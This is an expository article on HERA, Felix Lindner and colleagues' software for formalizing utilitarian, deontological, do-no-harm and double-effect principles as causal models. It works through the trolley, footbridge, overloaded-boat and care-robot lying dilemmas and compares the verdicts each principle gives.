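# Felix Lindner's formalization of utilitarian, deontological and double-effect principles in HERA

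## Describing a moral dilemma as a causal model

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library for judging whether an action is morally permissible. A user describes a situation in a small formal model, chooses one of the agent's available actions, and checks it against several moral principles, including utilitarianism and the principle of double effect. The library reports a separate verdict for each principle, without combining the verdicts or choosing among them. The computer scientist Felix Lindner and the philosopher Martin Mose Bentzen developed HERA, with Bernhard Nebel and others, for robots that might have to make moral choices or discuss them with people.

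### Origins and aims

The project grew out of a problem with rescue robots. In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a robot that keeps people, represented by other robots, out of a dangerous area by moving into their path. Slides from *Machine Ethics*, a University of Edinburgh teaching session on HERA, explain that blocking someone's way causes a small discomfort but turns the person back from the danger. When two people are equally far away, however, the robot may dither between them and save neither. On Robohub, Winfield describes one run in which the robot rescued one of the two and another in which it rescued neither.

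Bentzen, at the Technical University of Denmark, took up this dilemma in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). The paper's lasting contribution to HERA was a method for representing actions, causes, intentions and values formally, so that one can determine whether double effect permits an action by checking whether a certain formula is true. Bentzen explained in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016) that the method combined the philosopher John Horty's logic of agency with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs. In the same paper, Bentzen argued that different principles suit different settings. Most civilian robots should avoid making anyone worse off, while a robot in a disaster might need the looser principle of double effect or, very rarely, plain utilitarianism. Bentzen acknowledged that precise criteria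 for telling the settings apart were difficult to find.

In *Formal Ethics for Social Robots*, Bentzen dates the start of HERA, a joint project with Lindner, to the same year. Lindner was then a lecturer at the University of Freiburg. He became junior professor for explainable artificial intelligence at Ulm in October 2019 and died on 23 April 2023, according to Ulm University's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*. The HERA library first appeared in print in 2017, in a short report whose abstract is reproduced in Lindner's *Felix Lindner Publications*. It could then apply double effect, utilitarianism and a rule against causing harm. Later that year, *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, gave the full definitions and added a principle based on Pareto dominance, which rules out an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none.

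Both 2017 papers also presented IMMANUEL, a talking robot that runs HERA and gives reasons for its verdicts. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people discuss with the robot whether a lie was permissible in a given situation. The robot first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant, and then asked for a justification. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgments started out more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation.

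Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel offered three reasons for giving a robot several moral principles, even though one would be simpler. A course of action that passes several principles may be acceptable to more people. Where the principles disagree, the robot has grounds to hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also give different robots different moral personalities. None of these reasons depends on any one principle being the correct moral theory, which fits the researchers' stated aim of integrating moral theories without trying to settle which is right.

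### The moral ideas HERA has to represent

The standard test is the switch case, a version of the trolley problem that goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead.

In act utilitarianism, only outcomes determine whether an action is right. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), define an action as obligatory if and only if it produces the most utility among the competing actions. The bystander should therefore throw the switch, because one death is better than five. Deontology is a broad family of views that focus on the act itself. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use a narrow form in which an action is permissible exactly when it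 is morally good or neutral in itself, whatever follows.

Many people also think it matters whether the bystander kills or merely lets die, which is the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Their opponents almost universally disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The question also has practical consequences, because if the distinction doesn't matter morally, there should be no moral objection to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible.

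The principle of double effect applies to actions with both good and bad results. It allows an agent to cause harm if the agent does not intend the harm, does not use it to reach the good result, and has a good enough reason to accept it. In the switch case, the one person's death is a side effect, since the five would also survive if the sidetrack were empty.

A formal model that covers all of these views must therefore record how good or bad things are, what causes what, and what the agent is trying to do.

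### The parts of a causal agency model

HERA represents a dilemma as a causal agency model, which Lindner and colleagues define as a list of six parts, (A, C, F, I, u, W). Every variable is Boolean, meaning either true or false, with no probabilities or degrees.

A is the set of action variables. In the switch case, a₁ stands for throwing the switch and a₂ for refraining. C is the set of consequence variables, where c₁ is true if the one person on the sidetrack dies and c₂ is true if the five on the main track die. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as c₂ ("the five die") or ¬c₂ ("the five do not die").

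F holds the structural equations, one for each consequence. A structural equation fixes whether a consequence occurs, given the actions and the other consequences. The switch case needs two:

- c₁ := a₁ (the one dies if the bystander throws the switch)
- c₂ := ¬a₁ (the five die if the bystander does not throw it)

Equations can also use "and" and "or", and they can form chains. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give a domestic example. The light goes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the person can read a book if the light is on. (The state of the bulb is a background variable, an extra kind of variable that the 2018 version of the model adds for circumstances outside the agent's control.)

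W contains the agent's options. Each option assigns true to exactly one action variable and false to the rest, so the switch case has two options. Once an option is fixed, the equations determine the consequences level by level, first those that depend only on actions, then those that depend on first-level consequences, and so on.

This procedure works only if the equations contain no loops. One variable depends on another if switching the second between true and false, with all other inputs held fixed, can change the value of the first. HERA forbids any chain of dependence that leads from a variable back to itself. If a modeller wrote c₁ := c₂ and c₂ := c₁, the equations would hold whether both variables were true or both were false, and the agent's choice would not determine which. With c₁ := c₂ and c₂ := ¬c₁, no assignment would satisfy the equations. Because loops are forbidden, a modeller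 must represent two consequences that reinforce each other, such as a panic and a stampede, as a single variable or as a series of separate variables for successive moments.

The function u assigns each action and consequence a utility, a whole number for how good or bad it is. Lindner and colleagues count lives, so the deaths have utilities u(c₁) = −1 and u(c₂) = −5, and survival has utilities u(¬c₁) = 1 and u(¬c₂) = 5. Their definition assigns utilities only to variables, but the worked examples also need them for negations, so in practice u covers literals.

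Finally, I contains a set of intentions for each action. The set for throwing the switch is {a₁, ¬c₂}, meaning that the bystander intends to throw the switch and intends that the five not die. The death of the one, c₁, is left out of the set because it is unintended. Each set must include the action itself, may not contain both a variable and its negation, and may include only consequences on which the action has a causal influence.

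### Interventions and the but-for test

The equations show which consequences go with which option. Principles that distinguish doing from allowing, or means from side effects, also require a test of whether one thing caused another. HERA uses a test based on interventions, taken from the work of Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

An intervention forces chosen variables to be true or false, overriding their usual equations. Lindner and Bentzen specify that the other variables then take the values their own equations give them. Read literally, the wording of the 2017 paper left every variable outside the intervention with its old value, so forcing a cause to be false would never change an effect. The paper's examples show, however, that these values were meant to be recalculated.

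Write M for the model, w for the chosen option, and M[¬y] for the model after an intervention that makes y false. A literal y is then an actual but-for cause of a formula φ if and only if two things hold:

1. y and φ are both true in M under w.
2. φ is false in M[¬y] under w.

In plain terms, both things happened, and without the first the second would not have.

When the bystander throws the switch, a₁ is true, so c₁ is true and the one person dies. If a₁ is forced to be false, the equation c₁ := a₁ makes c₁ false, and the person lives. Throwing the switch is therefore a but-for cause of the death. It is also a but-for cause of the rescue, because if a₁ is false, the equation c₂ := ¬a₁ makes c₂ true and the five die.

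The test is deliberately simple. Halpern's theory contains more elaborate definitions for cases where the test gives odd results, but Lindner and colleagues judged these unnecessary for their examples.

### Refraining

The variable for refraining, a₂, appears in neither equation. This follows a rule in HERA that refraining gets its own action variable, which never appears in any structural equation.

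One reason for giving refraining its own variable is to distinguish it from the other options. With two options, ¬a₁ would be enough, but with three, "does not throw the switch" would also be true of a bystander who shouted a warning. The other reason is moral. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney write that under this rule refraining "never causes anything". They regard this as the way causal agency models express the difference between causing harm and letting it happen.

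Suppose the bystander refrains, so a₂ is true, a₁ is false, and the five die. The but-for test forces a₂ to be false. This intervention sets only a₂, so a₁ stays false and the five still die. The model now describes a bystander who performs neither action. No option in W allows this, but an intervention may produce it.

| Situation | a₁ (throw) | a₂ (refrain) | c₁ (one dies) | c₂ (five die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
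| The bystander throws the switch | true | false | true | false |
| The same, with a₁ forced false | false | false | false | true |
| The bystander refrains | false | true | false | true |
| The same, with a₂ forced false | false | false | false | true |

The outcome changes in the first pair of rows but not in the second, so throwing the switch causes a death and refraining causes none, even though five people die.

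This result depends heavily on how the modeller writes the equations. Suppose the second equation were c₂ := a₂, "the five die if the bystander refrains". Exactly one action is true in each available option, so the new equation predicts the same deaths as the old one. However, forcing a₂ to be false now saves the five, so refraining becomes a but-for cause of their deaths, and throwing the switch no longer counts as a cause of the rescue. The two models predict the same outcomes for every available option but assign different causes, and only HERA's rule about refraining excludes the second model.

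Even with the original equations, whether the bystander's inaction causes the five deaths depends on which literal is tested. When the bystander refrains, ¬a₁ and c₂ are both true, and forcing a₁ to be true would save the five. By the definition, *not throwing the switch* (¬a₁) is therefore a but-for cause of the five deaths, but *refraining* (a₂) causes nothing. HERA's principles depend on what the chosen action variable causes, so the test is applied to a₂ and never to ¬a₁. The framework thus assumes the distinction between doing and allowing, and the mathematics provides no argument for it to those who reject it, as most consequentialists do. The utilitarian principle is unaffected because it ignores causation.

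### What the modeller decides

Building the model takes a good deal of moral judgment before any principle is applied, partly in choosing the variables. Three encodings of the same trolley story use different variables, all reasonable for the questions they address. The 2017 encoding treats the five people as a group and leaves out the trolley. Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 version gives each of the six people a separate survival variable, because applying Kant's principle requires knowing how an action affects each person. The 2019 paper on plans evaluates whole sequences of actions, so it tracks the positions of the lever and the tram at successive moments.

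The modeller also has to choose the numbers. Counting deaths treats all lives as equal, which many people would accept, but it is harder to assign a value to the act itself. In a version of the case with one person on each track, Lindner and Möllney give both pulling the lever and refraining a utility of 0, so HERA's deontological principle permits both. They point out that in many textbooks deontology forbids pulling the lever, and that a modeller who agrees can get that result by giving the pull a negative utility. They conclude that a moral judgment depends on the model of the situation as well as on the principle. This is fair, but it also means that a verdict from HERA's deontological principle is close to a restatement of what the modeller entered.

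Intentions may be the least constrained part of the model. In the usual telling, the bystander clearly intends to prevent the five deaths, as Lindner and colleagues say. A bystander who throws the switch out of hatred for the person on the sidetrack would instead have the intentions {a₁, c₁}, with the same equations and utilities. Both sets of intentions meet the formal conditions, and nothing else in the model determines which to use.

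The modeller lists the actions, the consequences and their equations, and the other parts of the model in a short file, which the Python package "ethics" reads. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, praises HERA's flexibility but objects that a human has to build the causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them in the light of new information. Lindner and colleagues had named the need to engineer models as a limitation in 2017, and they partly addressed it with an extension. In it, the robot holds several candidate models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities when it sees people praise or condemn an outcome. Their worked example covers only uncertainty about utilities, and they left causal knowledge and intentions to future work, so the survey's objection still applies to the equations.

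## Writing the moral principles as permissibility checks

HERA expresses each moral principle as a logical formula. An action is permissible under a principle if the formula is true in the option where the agent performs that action, and forbidden otherwise.

Lindner and Möllney set out a small language for writing these formulas. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", it has the following statements:

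- Good(p), Bad(p) and Neutral(p) mean that the utility u(p) is above, below or equal to zero.
- I(p) means that the agent intends p.
- Causes(p, q) means that p is a but-for cause of q.

The paper prints the condition for Bad(p) as 0 < u(p), the same as for Good(p), but its verdicts require the version given here. The language cannot add or compare utilities, so the utilitarian principle also needs the arithmetic that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel included in 2017.

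The running example in Lindner and Möllney's paper is a symmetric trolley problem. A trolley is about to kill person 1, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a second track, where it will kill person 2. Let a₁ be pulling the lever, a₂ refraining, and d₁ and d₂ the two deaths. The structural equations are d₁ := ¬a₁ and d₂ := a₁. Each death has utility −1, each survival 1, and each action 0. A bystander who pulls the lever intends to pull it and to save person 1, and a bystander who refrains intends only to refrain. Both options have the same total utility, so any disagreement between principles about this case must come from something other than total utility.

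### Utilitarianism, deontology and do-no-harm

Under the utilitarian principle, an option is permissible if no available option has a higher total utility. Write cons(w) for all the consequence literals that are true under option w, and let u add up their utilities. Then w is permissible if and only if

u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(w′)) for every option w′ in W.

In the symmetric trolley, pulling the lever gives u(¬d₁) + u(d₂) = 1 − 1 = 0, and refraining gives u(d₁) + u(¬d₂) = −1 + 1 = 0. The options tie, so both are permissible. The check depends on the utilities, the list of options and the outcomes that the equations predict. It does not use intentions or the but-for test. The total covers only consequences, so it excludes the utility of the act itself. Even if a modeller gives lying a utility of −1, a lie lowers the total only if one of its consequences, such as a false belief, has a negative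 utility.

The Pareto principle uses the same information but compares options one consequence at a time, and permits any option that no other option dominates. It does not offset one person's loss against another's gain, so it too permits both options here.

The deontological principle permits an action α if and only if

¬Bad(α), that is, u(α) ≥ 0.

The verdict depends only on the utility of the act itself, so the check permits both options in the symmetric trolley case. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* lists two other deontological checks in the library, one that focuses on intentions and one, based on Kant, that focuses on the people affected.

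The do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes nothing bad:

for every consequence literal c, Bad(c) → ¬Causes(α, c).

The principle forbids pulling the lever because doing so is a but-for cause of person 2's death. It permits refraining, as in every HERA model, because refraining never causes anything. Its verdicts depend on the structural equations and on which consequences are bad, but not on intentions, the act's utility or how bad each harm is. Adding more people to the first track would therefore not make pulling permissible.

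Lindner and Möllney class do-no-harm as a consequentialist principle because it judges acts by what they bring about. The label is a little misleading, because the principle relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

### The five conditions of double effect

The principle of double effect uses every part of the model that the simpler checks use, and adds the agent's intentions. Lindner and colleagues gave it five conditions in 2017. In the version below, c and c′ stand for consequences that the action α causes, including negated ones such as "person 1 does not die":

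1. The act is good or neutral in itself: ¬Bad(α).
2. The agent intends nothing bad: for every c, I(c) → ¬Bad(c).
3. The agent intends something good: for some c, I(c) ∧ Good(c).
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: for every c and c′, ¬(Bad(c) ∧ Good(c′) ∧ Causes(c, c′)).
5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of everything the act causes add up to more than 0.

Pulling the lever in the symmetric trolley passes the first four conditions. The act is neutral, and the bystander intends only to save person 1. Person 2's death is not a means to the rescue, because if an intervention makes d₂ false while the bystander still pulls the lever, the trolley still leaves the first track and person 1 still lives. But pulling fails the last condition, which requires a total above 0, because one death and one survival add up to 0. The utilitarian principle permits pulling because it accepts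 a tie.

### From single actions to plans

A household robot usually carries out a series of actions, and judging each one alone can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian check applied step by step would forbid any step that temporarily lowered utility, even if a much larger benefit depended on it. Lindner and colleagues therefore rewrote the principles in 2019 to apply to whole plans. According to Lindner's publication list, a journal version followed in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020.

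The new model describes the world by facts, such as "the lever is on the left". Each action has preconditions and effects, and some events, such as the trolley's advance, happen by themselves at fixed times. The agent's goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end, and it replaces the separate intentions for each action. The value of an outcome is the sum of the utilities of all facts in the final state, so a harm that the agent causes and later repairs does not count unless the modeller adds a permanent fact to record it.

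The deontological and utilitarian principles carry over directly. A plan passes the deontological check if every action in it has a utility of at least 0. It passes the utilitarian check if its final state has at least as much utility as any other state the agent could have reached.

The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if every bad fact in its final state would still be there no matter which action or actions were skipped. (If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the model skips that one too.) Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would miss some harms. Suppose gas is leaking from an open valve, and a robot closes the valve and then reopens it. Gas is leaking at the end, as it would be if the robot had done nothing, but skipping only the second action would have stopped the leak, so the principle forbids the plan. Lindner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier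 rule by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, which accepts a harm at the end if it was already present at the start.

The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, is stricter. It forbids a plan if some other plan, even one with entirely different actions, would avoid any of the harms in the first plan's final state. In the symmetric trolley problem it would permit neither option, because each death could be avoided by choosing the other option.

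### Harm as a means to the goal

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. It forbids a plan if a bad fact in the final state is a means to any part of the goal. Like do-no-harm, it ignores how bad a harm is and whether the actions are bad in themselves, but it also considers the goal.

"Means" is difficult to define. Lindner and colleagues delete an effect from the plan, leave the actions otherwise unchanged, and check whether the goal is still achieved. If the same effect occurs several times, the test has to specify which occurrences to delete. Lindner and colleagues use two examples to show that the obvious choices fail.

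In the first example, a robot switches on an electric light and also lights a candle, so that an object in the room becomes visible. Illumination is a means to seeing the object. But deleting the illumination from only one source changes nothing, because the other still lights the object. The object becomes invisible only if both are deleted.

Deleting every occurrence at once, as this suggests, fails in the second example. The plan there includes two presses of a toggle switch, each of which reverses the state of a light. Deleting both presses doesn't change the final state, because the two reversals cancel out, but deleting only one does, so the presses matter.

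The definition therefore covers every possible set of actions. A fact is a means to part of the goal if that part is achieved and, for at least one set, deleting the fact from the actions' effects would prevent that part from being achieved. If an effect occurs 20 times, there are more than a million sets to consider.

Do-no-instrumental-harm tolerates harmful side effects, but it can still be the stricter of the two harm principles, as a case constructed by Lindner and colleagues shows. At the start, a harm h, another fact p and the goal g are all false. The plan's only action makes p and h true. An automatic event then achieves g if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true in any case.

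| What happens | p and h before the event | Is the goal achieved? | Is there harm at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out the plan | both true | yes | yes |
| The same action, without its effect h | p true, h false | no | yes |
| The agent skips the action | both false | yes | yes |

Deleting h from the action's effects prevents the goal, so the harm is a means and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the plan. Skipping the action does not prevent the harm, so do-no-harm permits the plan. The verdicts differ because the do-no-harm check removes whole actions, while the do-no-instrumental-harm check removes single effects. The example is artificial, but it shows that neither principle implies the other.

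### Two versions of double effect

For plans, double effect again has five conditions. The plan must pass the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm checks. The goal must contain at least one good fact and no bad ones, and the final state must have a total utility above 0. These conditions resemble those of the 2017 version, but two of the changes can alter a verdict.

One difference between the 2017 and 2019 versions concerns harmful means. The 2017 version forbids an act if a harm it causes leads to any good consequence, even one the agent wasn't aiming at. The 2019 version forbids the act only if the harm serves the goal. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient's life with an operation that leaves a disability, and the disability later entitles the patient to an insurance payment. The 2017 version forbids the operation because the disability causes the payment. The 2019 version permits it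 because the patient would have survived without the disability. This is closer to the traditional idea, which concerns harm that the agent uses as a means. But the 2019 version is stricter in one respect, because it also forbids harm that serves a morally neutral part of the goal.

The other change is that the total, which in 2017 covered only what the act causes, covers everything in the final state in 2019. Suppose an agent can pull one person out of a pond without harming anyone, while a distant accident kills ten people whatever the agent does. If each survival counts as 1 and each death as −1, the rescue causes a total of 1 and passes the 2017 condition. Under the 2019 condition the total is 1 − 10 = −9 and the rescue fails, so the verdict now depends on how much of the world the modeller includes.

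Lindner and colleagues call this last condition a weaker form of utilitarianism because the plan does not have to be the best one available. This description is only partly right. In the pond example, letting the person drown would give −11, so the utilitarian principle permits the rescue, but this condition forbids it.

The 2019 version did not completely replace the earlier one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) describes the double-effect check in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. Like the 2017 version, this check forbids using a negative consequence as a causal means to a positive one, and weighs the consequences of the action.

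### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how hard each check is for a computer in the worst case, as plans and models get larger.

The deontological check takes *polynomial* time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here it grows only in proportion to the length of the plan, because the program just looks up each action's utility.

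Checking whether a plan satisfies do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is *co-NP-complete*. In co-NP problems, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. To show that a plan violates do-no-harm, for example, one names a harm and the actions to skip, then runs the shortened plan. Showing that a plan is permissible may require ruling out every selection of actions, and the number of selections doubles with each added action. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

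The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of co-NP and is probably larger. The checks are this hard because they compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. The proof for utilitarianism adds two actions to an arbitrary planning problem. One earns 1 point immediately, and the other earns another point only after the agent has reached the original goal. Nothing else has any value. A plan that just collects the first point is therefore permissible if and only if the original goal cannot be reached, so checking that one-step plan solves the original planning problem.

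Double effect is probably easier to check than utilitarianism, even though it has five conditions and utilitarianism can be stated in one line. This is because the program checks double effect by examining variations of a single plan, but has to search for better plans to check utilitarianism. These are worst-case results, and a trolley problem with two options is easy to check under any of the principles.

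Explaining a verdict can take longer than reaching it. Lindner and Möllney extract reasons from the formulas by finding the smallest sets of facts that settle the verdict, such as the fact that refraining does not cause person 1's death. Their program lists every such set, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. In the symmetric trolley case, finding the reasons for the verdict on refraining was very fast under the do-no-harm principle but took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under double effect.

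### Other formalizations of double effect

Other researchers were formalizing double effect at about the same time, and they made different choices about causation and intention.

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) wrote the doctrine of double effect as three rules in a logic programming language. The rules forbid an action that is bad in itself, that causes a bad event which leads to a good one, or that does more harm than good overall. Unlike HERA, they accept an exact balance of harm and good. The program finds causes by following chains in which one event creates a condition that a later event needs, without checking what would have happened otherwise. This avoids the search through selections of effects, and the candle and the electric light would each count as a cause of the illumination. Berreby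 and colleagues included no separate rule about intention because they treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, so their rules cannot identify an agent who wants a harm for its own sake. They planned to represent intentions explicitly in later work.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a much richer logic than HERA's, which can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. In their trolley simulations, the program derives the agent's intention from the agent's belief that it ought to save the people on the track, whereas a HERA modeller enters intentions by hand. The benefit must also exceed the harm by a chosen margin, not just by any amount. They included a condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but did not formalize it because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical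 preferences.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means removes the people and things involved in an event, whereas HERA would remove only the event. Under their test, a thrown stone is a means to breaking a window because the window would stay intact without the stone. They acknowledged that the test becomes unintuitive when the cause and effect involve the same object. For example, if someone hits a window with a bat, removing everything involved in the blow also removes the window.

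Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketched, as preliminary work, a simpler test for planning programs. It counts one effect as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first and a later action produces the second. In a 2018 workshop paper, Lindner and colleagues objected with the example of a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so by this test Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice having tea. HERA's test sensibly rules this out, because Alice would still have got her tea if the announcement had not made Bob want any. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the simpler test.

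## Comparing the verdicts on trolley-style dilemmas

In 2017 Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel chose three of their principles partly because these give different verdicts on three dilemmas: the switch case, an overloaded boat and a care robot that lies. The 2019 paper on plans added the footbridge case. Möllney's bachelor's thesis, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (2019), which Lindner supervised, works through several of the same cases. It also gives a single-action version of do-no-instrumental-harm, the fourth condition of double effect used on its own.

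### The switch case

If the bystander throws the switch, one person dies and five survive, for a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4. If the bystander refrains, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits only throwing the switch. The Pareto principle permits both options, because each spares someone who dies under the other.

The 2019 model treats throwing the switch as a neutral act, so the deontological principle permits it. Do-no-harm forbids it, because the one person would have lived if the bystander had left the switch alone. Do-no-instrumental-harm permits it, because the death is only a side effect. Double effect also permits it, because the act is neutral, the goal is good, the harm is not a means and total utility is positive. The Asimovian principle permits neither option, as in the symmetric trolley problem.

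Published answers conflict on whether double effect permits refraining. Lindner and colleagues mark the principle as not applicable in their table of verdicts, because refraining has no consequences of its own to assess, but they call refraining permissible in the text of the same paper. In Möllney's thesis, the principle forbids refraining, because the bystander intends no good consequence (the third condition) and the total utility is not above 0 (the fifth).

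Möllney calculates that total as −4 by counting everything that happens when the bystander refrains. The definition counts only what the act causes, and refraining causes nothing, so the total should be 0, which still fails the condition. Taken literally, the 2017 definition supports Möllney's verdict, but it would also forbid refraining in every HERA model. That is an odd result for a principle meant to determine when an agent may cause harm, so "not applicable" seems the most sensible of the three answers.

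### The footbridge case

The 2019 model of the footbridge has two variables. The large man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the five workers are either alive or dead. Pushing the man leaves him dead on the track. The trolley then advances automatically and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The agent's goal is for the five to survive.

The man counts as 1 if he is on the bridge and −1 if he is dead on the track, and the five count as 5 if they live and −5 if they die. Pushing gives −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, as in the switch case, so utilitarianism again permits only pushing. The model also gives the push itself a utility of −1, which the utilitarian total leaves out. Including it would lower the total for pushing to 3 without changing the verdict.

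The deontological principle forbids pushing because of that −1. Do-no-harm forbids it because the man would otherwise have stayed alive on the bridge. The Asimovian principle again permits neither option.

Under double effect, pushing meets three of the five conditions: the goal contains something good, it contains nothing bad, and the final total is above 0. The first condition fails because the push is bad in itself. The fourth fails because the man's death is a means to the goal. To test this, Lindner and colleagues delete "the man is dead on the track" from the effects of the push and run the plan again. The man remains on the bridge, nothing stops the trolley, and the five die. HERA can therefore output two separate reasons for the verdict.

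The second reason is the more informative, since the first only repeats a number that the modeller entered. Möllney's encoding of the case leaves the push neutral and uses two equations:

- c₁ := push (the man dies if the bystander pushes him)
- c₂ := c₁ (the five survive if the man dies)

Forcing c₁ to be false makes c₂ false, so the death is still a means and double effect still forbids pushing. The principle therefore distinguishes this case from the switch case without a prior judgment that pushing people is wrong, provided the modeller treats the man's death and the blocking of the track by his body as a single fact, or as directly linked.

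### The boat case

A boat is about to sink because it is overloaded. If the crew throw the heaviest person overboard, the other three passengers will survive. Let a₁ be throwing that person into the sea. The 2017 model has three equations:

- c₁ := ¬a₁ (the boat sinks if the crew do not throw the person overboard)
- c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₁ (the heaviest person dies if thrown overboard *or* if the boat sinks)
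- c₃ := c₁ (the other three die if the boat sinks)

The deaths have utilities u(c₂) = −1 and u(c₃) = −3, and survival has utilities 1 and 3 respectively. Throwing the person overboard gives −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining gives −1 − 3 = −4, so utilitarianism permits only throwing. This time the Pareto principle gives the same verdict, because the heaviest person dies either way, so throwing is worse for nobody and better for three people.

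Double effect also permits it, even though the crew appear to be killing one person to save the rest. The but-for test starts from the case where the crew throw the person overboard, and forces a₁ to be false. The boat then sinks, c₁ becomes true, and c₂ stays true. The heaviest person would have died anyway, so throwing is not a but-for cause of the death. It does cause the other three to survive, which is worth 3, so the total in the fifth condition is 3 and excludes the death.

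Lindner and colleagues use this point to explain why the death does not violate the fourth condition. The equations also support a second explanation. If c₂ is forced to be false while the crew still throw the person overboard, the boat stays afloat, because whether it sinks depends only on a₁. The loss of weight saves the other three, who would survive even if the person in the water lived.

Do-no-harm would permit throwing because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, the act does not cause the only bad consequence. The Asimovian principle would also permit it, since the heaviest person dies under every option.

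All seven principles permit throwing a person into the sea. One of the original reasons for giving a robot several principles was the hope that they would agree in this way, but their verdicts are not independent of each other. If the heaviest person would survive the sinking, the second equation would be c₂ := a₁, and the case would have the same structure as the switch case. Do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle would then forbid throwing, and the Pareto principle would permit both options.

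Small differences in wording matter too. In Möllney's version of a similar case, a government can shoot down a hijacked plane with 100 passengers before it hits a building with 500 people. Möllney writes the equation for the passengers' deaths as "shoots or refrains", which breaks HERA's rule about refraining and makes shooting a but-for cause of their deaths.

### The lying case

A care robot looks after the elderly Mr. Smith, who has no motivation to exercise. The robot tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but it works. With a₁ for lying, the equations form a chain:

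- c₁ := a₁ (Mr. Smith has a false belief)
- c₂ := c₁ (he is motivated)
- c₃ := c₂ (he exercises)
- c₄ := c₃ (he is healthy)

Mr. Smith's false belief has utility −1, his good health 5 and his poor health −5. The robot intends only to lie and to make him healthy. Lying has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining has −5, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie. The Pareto principle permits both options, because lying improves his health but gives him a false belief.

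Double effect forbids the lie because the fourth condition fails. The other four hold: the act is neutral in this version of the model, the robot intends something good and nothing bad, and the total utility is 4. The fourth fails because, when c₁ is forced to be false, Mr. Smith is not motivated, does not exercise and is not healthy. His false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his good health.

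Lindner and colleagues also describe a deontological version, which assigns the −1 to the lie itself. Double effect still forbids lying, but now because the lie fails the first condition. If the false belief is then neutral, this change reverses the verdicts of three simpler principles. Deontology would forbid the lie, while do-no-harm and do-no-instrumental-harm would permit it because it would no longer cause anything bad.

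### The four cases together

The table gives the verdict on intervening in each case. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from the definitions but does not appear in the published work. The lying column uses the version in which the false belief is bad and the lie is neutral. The boat column assumes that throwing someone overboard is a neutral act, since the 2017 model assigns it no utility.

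| Principle | Throw the switch | Push the man | Throw the person overboard | Lie to Mr. Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted* | permitted | permitted |
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden | permitted* | permitted* |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden | permitted* | forbidden* |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | permitted* | forbidden* |
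| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted* | forbidden* |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

In these four models, double effect gives the same verdicts as do-no-instrumental-harm. Its other conditions would matter for an agent with a bad aim, or for a harm larger than the benefit, but none of these cases includes either.

### Giving reasons for a verdict

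HERA can also report the reasons for a verdict. Lindner and Möllney extract them from the principle's own formula, so a modeller who adds a new principle doesn't have to write explanations for it. They distinguish two main kinds of reason.

A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of true statements that guarantees the verdict. It corresponds to a *prime implicant*, a smallest "and" statement that guarantees a formula. A *necessary reason* is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different. It corresponds to a *prime implicate*, a smallest "or" statement that is true whenever the formula is.

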